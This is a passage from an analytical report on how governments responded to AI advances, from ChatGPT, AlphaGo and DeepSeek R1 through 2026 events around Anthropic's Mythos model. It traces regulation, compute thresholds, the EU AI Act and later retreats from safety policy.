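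No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. But the letter's signatories also wanted specialised regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, labels for AI-generated content and outside audits. Governments adopted versions of several of these ideas before the end of the year. Other people had proposed them too, so officials may not have got them from the letter.

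There is better evidence that the institute's letter had influence in Brussels. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied with their own letter. They thought some of the institute's claims were alarmist, but they shared its concern about powerful AI. They promised rules designed for such systems and called for an international summit.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the second open letter on May 30. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, but notes that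 no leaders of Meta had signed. The letter proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could still sign it.

Eight days after the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, though planning may well have started before the statement. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. Leading politicians could therefore talk about extinction without embarrassment. In Overton's terms, however, the window had not yet shifted, because governments still would not consider a pause.

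### From a Senate hearing to an executive order

On May 16, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Altman, IBM's privacy chief Christina Montgomery and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry.

At the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. The hearing itself created no obligations for anyone. In September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing law, but Congress did not pass it.

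The White House first tried persuasion. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary promises to test their systems for dangers before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

Biden's executive order of October 30 went further. Much of it instructed federal agencies, which a president can do without Congress. To place duties on companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reports would have to describe the training, how the companies protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests.

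This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Outside researchers have estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the American threshold. The order therefore targeted future models rather than the ones that had alarmed people. It gave the government no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, which gave him more to worry about. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2017 that a Hollywood film might cause a panic about AI. The *Mission: Impossible* film seems to have added to Biden's concern, which had more to do with real systems.

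### The Bletchley summit

Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed the order. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose. They also agreed to study the risks together and meet again.

The declaration was not binding, but the summit led to new institutions. Britain turned a research team it had set up that spring into an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced a similar institute. Some governments and leading companies also agreed that governments should help test models before release. The British institute had no legal power to demand access to models, so it depended on the companies' cooperation.

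Britain's approach to regulation changed much less. In March, the day before the Garante's order, the government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and left existing regulators to apply general principles. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

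### How ChatGPT changed the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not cover general-purpose AI, but the Council, which represents the member states, had been working on the subject for a year when ChatGPT came out, even though people often say that ChatGPT forced EU legislators to add it. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after the launch, so the text shows roughly what the law might have looked like without ChatGPT.

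The Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023, and the two institutions then had to agree on a common text.

| Text | Which general-purpose AI it covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | Systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose, such as hiring | Rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission would adapt later |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All "foundation models", which companies can adapt to many purposes | Reduce foreseeable risks, check training data and register the model; for generative AI, also summarise copyrighted training material |
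| Final deal, December 2023 | All general-purpose models, with more duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models, also safety testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports |

The Council's text already made developers responsible for general-purpose AI, but only because of how others might use it. A large loophole let developers avoid these duties by forbidding all high-risk uses in good faith. After ChatGPT, legislators added duties that apply to the model itself, regardless of how anyone uses it.

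The category of systemic risk was also new. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. On the outside estimate, GPT-4 would be above the EU threshold. Article 55 of the final Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving such models to the Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this matters because regulators cannot deal with dangers they don't know about.

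ChatGPT's success made the Parliament more ambitious about regulating foundation models, but it also made some governments more reluctant. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, without penalties at first. By then, France and Germany had promising AI companies, and they feared that strict rules would hold these companies back. The disagreement nearly ended the negotiations. The final deal kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models.

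### Why some governments were faster

The familiar lags of 120 days for Italy, 334 for the United States and 373 for the EU are accurate, but they measure different things. The Italian order took effect immediately, whereas Biden's gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. The EU deal was a political agreement on a law that took effect on August 1, 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until a year after that. These are the lags until a company had to do something:

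| Government | First measure or agreed text | Duties on companies begin |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| China | Day 132 (draft) | Day 258 |
| United States | Day 334 | About day 424 |
| European Union | Day 373 | Day 976 |

The order is the same, but the EU's lag is now about eight times as long as Italy's rather than three times. China's figure leaves out the deep-synthesis rules, and including them would put China first.

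Existing powers explain much of this. The Garante only had to apply a law passed years earlier, Chinese agencies could write detailed rules under laws already in force, and Biden used a power in a 1950 law. The EU needed a new statute. The number of people who have to agree also matters. One official could block ChatGPT in Italy, while the AI Act needed the support of hundreds of members of Parliament and most of the EU's 27 governments.

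But governments can take time to use powers they already have. Biden could have invoked the Defense Production Act in January 2023 but did not do so until ten months later. His staff still had to decide what information they wanted and which companies should provide it.

Existing powers also limit what a government can do. The Garante had to treat ChatGPT as a privacy problem because the GDPR covers privacy. It could make OpenAI ask users their age, but it could not make the company show that its next model would be safe. The president could use the Defense Production Act to get information about powerful models, but still had no system for licensing them.

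Measures that a few people can adopt quickly may also be easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Repealing the EU's AI Act would require another round of negotiations between the Commission, Parliament and Council.

Even the EU was fast by historical standards. The United States took 23 years from the Wright brothers' first flight to pass a federal law on aviation safety, and 58 years from the first telephone patent to create the Federal Communications Commission. These comparisons overstate how quickly AI regulators acted, though, because they measure from an invention for aeroplanes and telephones but from the release of a popular product for AI. Measured from the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, the EU deal took about three and a half years.

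The 2026 analysis of regulatory delays counts China's August 2023 rules twice, as a response to ChatGPT after 8.5 months and as a response to GPT-4 after 5.0 months. This makes the Chinese government appear to be getting faster, when it had issued only one set of rules.

### American officials and lawmakers

Local elected officials in the US also became more willing to regulate AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), compares survey answers from 524 officials in spring 2022 with answers from 504 in May and June 2023. The officials served counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Three of the four researchers had ties to GovAI, and their 2022 survey provided a baseline from before ChatGPT existed.

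| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. The overall rise was statistically significant, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not, so the narrowing may be due to chance.

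Officials' support for regulating AI in general rose, but their support for the specific policies in the survey, such as checking hiring software for bias or requiring AI systems to be safe and fair, did not rise significantly. Many of these policies already had majority support across the two surveys. More than half of officials said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

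The survey can't show how much of the change was due to ChatGPT. The second round came after GPT-4, the pause letter and, for some officials, the Senate hearing. The researchers also questioned different people in each round, so they could not track individuals. But the timing fits Pew's polls, where public worry about AI rose between December 2022 and the summer of 2023.

Legislators proposed far more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022. Hatz and colleagues cite 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, up 440% from the year before, which implies about 35 in 2022. Only 14 of the 191, or 7%, became law that year, which fits Kingdon's view that attention alone is seldom enough to pass a law. State laws dealt with subjects such as police use of AI, profiling of consumers and faked political advertisements.

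### Did attention lead to regulation?

The 2026 analysis was also an attempt to test whether public attention leads to regulation. It combined a worldwide database of news articles, Google search data and a list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's launch, regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month, or about one every seven months, to 1.00 a month.

News coverage of AI was unusually positive during the same period. Regulators may therefore respond to a technology because it is prominent, even without a reported disaster. The analysis also found that search interest predicted how positive later coverage would be, but the tone of coverage did not predict search interest. This suggests that journalists were following the public's enthusiasm more than creating it.

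The tests of whether attention leads to regulation were inconclusive. Laws, news coverage, searches and AI capabilities all rose together, so it is hard to tell what caused what. The regulatory events were also hand-coded, with somebody deciding case by case what to include. The monthly rates imply only about 14 events before ChatGPT and 37 afterwards, and minor measures from 2016 are easier to overlook than those from 2024. The increase is too large for a few omissions to explain, but the exact ratio is unreliable. Some of the later events, such as the final stages of the AI Act, would also have happened without ChatGPT.

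The pattern was similar in Switzerland. Baumann and colleagues found that AI's share of Swiss news coverage tripled during the generative AI boom, and members of parliament submitted many more questions and motions about AI.

Politicians did not necessarily lead the public debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from industry 15 and politicians 14. The number of pieces grew quickly from January 2023, especially those about risks that AI already posed.

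Eleven pieces were mainly about long-term dangers such as human extinction. Politicians wrote none of them, and most of the politicians' pieces did not argue about risk at all. No computer scientist wrote about long-term dangers either. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces. A few determined academics can therefore produce much of a national debate about extinction, at least in a country the size of Sweden.

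The study covers more than twenty years, so its totals include years before ChatGPT. Only one person seems to have classified each article, and deciding whether a risk is long-term takes some judgement. More importantly, opinion pieces are a poor guide to what a government is doing. Sweden held the presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2023, and its officials chaired the Council when negotiations with the Parliament on the AI Act began that June.

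## When do capability jumps lead governments to promote AI rather than restrain it?

Regulation followed ChatGPT, but it is not the usual response to a visible jump in AI capability. After AlphaGo, South Korea and China made plans to build up their own AI industries, perhaps in response to it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, American leaders talked mostly about beating China. By then several governments had begun to back away from the safety policies of 2023.

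### AlphaGo in South Korea

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Most Koreans had expected Lee to win. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a newspaper's Go correspondent after a defeat: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol."

The match ended on March 15. Two days later President Park Geun-hye held a hastily arranged meeting with AI experts, and the government promised to spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, on AI by 2020. Park called AlphaGo a wake-up call, according to HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*, so the government openly linked the plan to the match. Youth unemployment had just reached a record 12.5%, and she hoped AI would create jobs.

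Officials wanted fewer rules for AI. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reports that a senior trade official promised to "drastically ease regulations" on March 14, before the last game. Meanwhile, the science ministry was speeding up plans for an AI research institute.

Only about 256 billion of the trillion won, roughly a quarter, was new money. *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a 2016 paper on priorities for AI investment by the state research planner 이, projected that the government would have spent the other 744 billion on AI by 2020 anyway. Of the 135 billion won budgeted for 2016, only 2.9 billion was for machine learning, the method behind AlphaGo, while brain research got 47.6 billion. The paper also describes fierce competition for the new funds, with some applicants relabelling existing projects as AI.

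Many Koreans were frightened as well as impressed. The HeraldK editorial *Reality check* acknowledged fears that AI would take over intellectual jobs or even threaten humanity, but called them overblown. It argued that the match had mainly shown how far Korea lagged behind. A state institute had rated the country's AI technology at 75 points, against 100 for the United States.

The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a second government plan, promised for later in 2016, to deal with the wider social consequences of automation. The plan came out in December, nine months after the investment plan, according to a list of national AI strategies by SPRI, a Korean software policy institute.

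### AlphaGo and China's national plan

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese Go player then ranked first in the world. On July 20, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the match China's "Sputnik moment". In a book extract published by TVO, he stresses that the plan followed less than two months later.

But the government was already writing the plan before Ke Jie played. *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (South China Morning Post, March 12, 2017) reports science minister Wan Gang as saying that officials were drafting it and expected to release it soon. At a briefing the day after the plan was published, vice-minister Li Meng traced it to a July 2016 proposal by a group of senior scientists and engineers, and did not mention AlphaGo (transcript, China's State Council, 2017).

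AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible trigger, because it took place four months before the scientists' proposal. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) recounts that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's success a Sputnik moment that made officials reconsider their strategy. Quartz reports that the professors, whom The New York Times did not name, said the Go defeats contributed to the government's ambitions. Their testimony is useful, but it is not an official explanation.

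AlphaGo also helped people who already wanted government support. China's parliament was in session on the day AlphaGo first beat Lee, and the heads of the speech-technology company iFLYTEK and the search company Baidu had brought proposals. Beijing Review's *China Expects Greater AI Support* (2016) says the result encouraged these lobbyists, who had seen favourable signs in a draft five-year plan the previous November. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) adds that the science ministry had a bureaucratic motive, because it had been losing influence and a national AI programme gave it a new role.

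Public pressure probably mattered less in China than in South Korea. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, which a government trying to satisfy an excited audience would be unlikely to do.

The State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017) gives the plan's best-known figure, 1 trillion yuan (about $148 billion), as the value that AI companies should produce, not as a government budget. The plan paired this promotion with calls for laws, ethical standards and safety supervision. China wrote detailed rules for algorithms and chatbots only several years later, when companies had products to regulate.

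Other governments were preparing AI strategies at the time without having watched a national champion lose. SPRI's list includes two American reports from October 2016 and a Japanese council that started work in April 2016. AlphaGo may therefore have led Asian governments to act sooner or promise more, but they would probably have promoted AI anyway.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and public access

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Governments had not required the staged release, and they did not adopt rules for language models in response.

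GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2, and it impressed journalists and programmers in the summer of 2020. OpenAI at first let only selected applicants use it, through a programming interface, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Again governments did very little. Specialists could explain why the model mattered, but few voters had heard of it. Its clearest political effect was in Brussels, where it featured in the early debate over the AI Act.

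South Korea's government responded to AlphaGo within two days, although nobody outside DeepMind could use it. People could follow a match against a famous champion without understanding the software. Public access still seems to be one reason ChatGPT had more effect. *Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT*, a 2023 column in the Asia Business Daily, describes AlphaGo as amazing but distant, whereas anyone could ask ChatGPT a question and get a competent answer. GPT-3 had no event comparable to the AlphaGo match, and by the time anyone could sign up for it, most people still had no reason to try a programmer's tool.

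A capability jump can become visible without public access, but access may affect what kind of response is possible. Italy's data protection authority could act to protect the privacy of ChatGPT's millions of users, whereas regulators had nothing similar to investigate with AlphaGo. However, the American reaction to DeepSeek suggests that access doesn't always lead to restraint.

### DeepSeek's R1

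DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. The model worked through problems step by step before answering, and roughly matched OpenAI's best public model of the same kind on many tests. DeepSeek had estimated that computing for the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost only $5.6 million. People could use R1 for free or download it and run it themselves. The company's app became the most popular free app in Apple's US store (DW, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025).

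A week after the release, investors worried that companies able to build good models so cheaply might need fewer expensive chips. On January 27, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly 17% of its value, or about $589 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* cites Forbes calling this the largest one-day loss for any company in history. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, put the fall in US stocks at more than $1 trillion.

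Trump described R1 that day as a wake-up call for American industry, as Park had described AlphaGo nine years earlier. In the same speech, he boasted of revoking Biden's AI regulations, according to The Daily Wire, and promised to "unleash our tech companies", according to Townhall. He also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI, since American companies could make the same savings.

R1 cannot have caused the policies Trump was defending, though it gave him another argument for them. He had revoked Biden's order a week earlier and announced a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI data centres the day after that.

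R1 could also have worried people who wanted to regulate AI. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each piece of text) times the number of pieces of text in the training data. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order. An official could have concluded that compute thresholds were too high, or that rules would have to apply to models anyone could download. In Washington, the argument about Chinese competition attracted far more attention.

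Several governments restricted DeepSeek, but over data and security concerns rather than R1's abilities. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on January 30, again using privacy law. Taiwan, Australia and some American states, including Texas, banned it from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. None of these measures stopped people from running the downloadable model on their own computers.

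American policy continued in the same direction. In April the administration required licences for sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier export controls, but in July it agreed to let them resume. That month it also published an AI Action Plan, arguing that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". At an event called "Winning the AI Race", Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres.

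### The retreat from safety policy

The retreat had begun well before R1, while Biden was still in office.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding EU rules for developers of foundation models |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the safety bill SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order |
| February 2025 | The US and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit's statement; the European Commission withdraws a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI |
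| June 2025 | The G7 countries issue a statement on AI that does not contain the word "safety" |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to delay parts of the AI Act |

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI lobbied against the bill fifteen months after Altman told the Senate that regulation was essential. Anthropic eventually wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned of damage to the state's economy.

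Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. R1 soon gave this objection some support. But the objection is a better argument for a different bill than for no bill, and a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

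The Paris summit of February 2025 officially succeeded the one at Bletchley Park, but its organisers concentrated on economic opportunity, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Jakub Kraus, 2025). Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the meeting ended with promises of investment on the order of a hundred billion. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gained the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation.

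The EU's proposed delay would give companies up to 16 more months to comply with the rules on uses such as hiring and policing, some of which date from the original proposal for the AI Act. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It did not propose to postpone the main duties for general-purpose models, which ChatGPT had influenced most and which were already in force.

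The retreat had limits in America too. Congress considered a multi-year ban on most state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

### Was the policy window too small?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, blames part of the retreat on those who had pushed for safety rules. Leicht argues that ChatGPT opened a policy window too small for their ambitions. They tried to pass binding rules against dangers that had mostly not appeared yet, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons.

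Leicht sees two problems with this. First, advocates usually hedged their warnings, but hurried officials remembered the frightening scenarios, so the advocates lost credibility when early tests suggested that AI gave little help with biological weapons. Second, regulation aimed at future dangers imposes paperwork immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life, so opposition is easy to organise.

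Leicht also thinks advocates made enemies through their alliances. To save the AI Act, they had to side with a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. SB 1047 had the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which critics could portray as merely wanting to slow AI down. The bill's opponents kept fighting it even after its sponsors made concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time.

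He would have preferred advocates to focus on building institutions such as the AI safety institutes. These gained expertise while provoking little resistance, and could make credible recommendations at the next opportunity to change policy.

The argument depends on there being another window, and Leicht says it is less persuasive if AI might improve so abruptly that no large warning comes first. The slow-takeoff forecast can therefore support waiting as well as preparing, since people who expect several warnings can let the first one pass and act on a later one. Open Philanthropy also feared premature regulation when it started funding AI policy.

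Events since the essay count both for and against it. The institutes outlasted Biden's order, as Leicht would expect, but within seven months the British and American governments had renamed them and changed what they worked on. The advocates may have warned officials about biological weapons too early, but their warnings look better founded than they did in December 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a new model would give people meaningful help with such weapons.

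It is also unclear whether waiting would have weakened the opposition. By 2025, AI companies had far more money, with OpenAI reporting revenue of $10 billion a year, and they had more to lose from regulation. A campaign that began then might have had better evidence, though.

### Elections, lobbying and rivalry with China

Trump's election explains the repeal of Biden's order and much of what happened in Paris. It also affected Europe, because the administration lobbied against implementing the AI Act. But, as Kraus points out, the election cannot explain why France turned against binding rules in late 2023, eighteen months after proposing duties for general-purpose AI. It also doesn't explain the defeat of SB 1047, since the politicians who stopped the bill were mostly Democrats.

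Lobbying is a better explanation for both of these cases. The French company Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, who had been President Emmanuel Macron's minister for digital affairs, warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

Rivalry with China made such arguments more persuasive, but it did not begin with R1 or Trump. According to the AI Now Institute, Biden's national security adviser was already calling for more American investment in AI to stay ahead of China in October 2024. The following month, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI better than humans at every task.

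Fading public attention is a less convincing explanation. Americans' concern about AI held steady during the retreat, and few voters had ever made it a priority, so there was little electoral pressure to lose. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which the share of people who thought AI products did more good than harm rose by 10 points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, but by only 4 in the United States, where policy changed most. Legislators' behaviour did fit Downs's attention cycle, because they lost enthusiasm once particular bills had identifiable costs.

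The retreat may also have been partly a return to normal, which would make 2023 the exception that needs explaining. Kraus reviews the G7's statements on AI since 2016 and finds that in the early ones the G7 mostly celebrated AI's benefits, with some attention to risk.

### What decides the direction

Comparing how different governments reacted to the same advance, and how one government reacted to different advances, helps to separate the possible causes.

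| Advance and government | Developer | Officials' main concern | What already existed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, South Korea | Foreign | Falling behind | Research programmes | Investment |
| AlphaGo, China | Foreign | Falling behind | Industry proposals and state plans | National AI plan |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Foreign | Privacy and children | EU privacy law | Temporary block |
| ChatGPT, United States | Domestic | Safety and security | Powers to demand information | Reporting duties |
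| R1, United States | Foreign | Losing the lead | Deregulation and data-centre plans | More promotion |
| R1, Italy | Foreign | Privacy | EU privacy law | Block |

A government's decision to promote AI after a capability jump depends more on whether officials think their own companies can compete than on whether the jump happened abroad. South Korea had Samsung and Naver, China had Baidu, and Mistral was founded in France partway through the negotiations on the AI Act. Foreign breakthroughs do not always lead governments to promote AI, as Italy showed when it blocked both an American and a Chinese chatbot. A government whose companies are clearly ahead may feel freer to ask them for safety tests, as Biden's did in 2023, but less free when a rival seems to be catching up.

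Whether people see an advance as a threat or an opportunity depends partly on who describes it. Koreans feared that AlphaGo's successors would take their jobs, but President Park presented AI as a source of jobs for the young. Comparisons with Sputnik also encourage governments to promote AI, because Americans remember the satellite as a reason to build better rockets. Regulators find it easier to act on threats to privacy than on the possibility of mass unemployment.

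The most consistent pattern is that governments responded with proposals they had already prepared, as Kingdon's theory would predict. This pattern does little to predict future responses, though, because a large government usually has several proposals ready with different aims. In January 2025 the United States had both a plan for more data centres and an executive order that required reports on powerful models. Officials could have responded to R1 by lowering the order's threshold to cover cheaper models if Trump had not revoked the order a week before the market fell.

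## How did governments react to Claude Mythos and later advances in 2026?

In early 2026 the Trump administration was still trying to reduce AI regulation. On March 20 the White House published a framework for AI legislation, which MeriTalk's *White House Unveils National AI Policy Framework* (2026) describes as light-touch. Its main aim was to get Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The framework placed no duties on anyone, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that it made recommendations to Congress but gave federal agencies no instructions.

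Eighteen days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Within ten weeks, Trump signed an order on government testing of such models, and his administration barred foreigners from using two of them.

| Date in 2026 | Days after Mythos | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos; the Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair meet bank chiefs |
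| May 6 | 29 | A White House adviser compares vetting AI models to approving drugs |
| May 21 | 44 | Trump cancels the signing of an executive order |
| June 2 | 56 | Trump signs a revised order |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | 66 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models |
| June 30 | 84 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |

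### Early warnings to officials

American officials knew about Mythos before most of the public did. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that news of the model leaked at the end of March. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the government before the announcement.

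A week before the Mythos announcement, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two cybersecurity firms. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Varghese (2026), *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, which relies on a CNBC report.

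The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes an April call on which Vance, alarmed partly by a White House briefing, warned that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The Journal lists Elon Musk and Secretary of State Marco Rubio among the participants, but the other report does not mention them, so there may have been two calls. If there was only one, Vance was reacting to what he had heard in private, before Anthropic announced anything.

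On April 7 Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met at short notice with the heads of several of the largest American banks, many of whom were already in Washington for another event. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials told the executives to take Mythos seriously and use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but did not describe any specific threat to banks.

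Officials had little to prohibit at this stage because Anthropic had chosen to give Mythos to only about 40 companies. Under this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, the companies would repair important software before anyone else built a similar model. The administration wanted both to limit access to Mythos and to benefit from it. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that officials pressed for federal agencies to get the model, while the Journal reports that they asked Anthropic not to extend it to more companies.

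The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But on April 17, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss Mythos.

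### The order Trump cancelled

In early May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI.

On May 6 Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that companies should release risky models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. A similar system for AI would have been much stronger than Biden's 2023 order, which only demanded information.

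The idea divided the administration. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who sided with industry. The investor David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, complained that people were treating the new models "like some existential threat".

The order that Trump planned to sign on May 21 was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. The lawyer Andrew Lee (2026) writes in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that companies could volunteer to share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and that the draft ruled out licences and penalties. Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

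Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reports that the three men persuaded the White House to call off the signing, but PYMNTS notes that Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay. Semafor also reports that OpenAI had supported the order. So AI companies were divided, and the opponents of even voluntary testing had better access to the president that week.

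Lee concluded on May 29 that federal regulation of AI safety was on indefinite hold. Trump signed a revised order four days later.

### What the June order required

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified.

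The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme with AI companies. A company could ask whether its model was above the threshold. If it was, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days (down from 90 in the cancelled draft) before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that this section could not be used to create compulsory licensing or approval.

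The binding parts of the order applied only to the government. For example, agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own computer systems, and the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. One industry source had asked Axios why the Treasury should lead this work, which normally belonged to agencies with more technical expertise.

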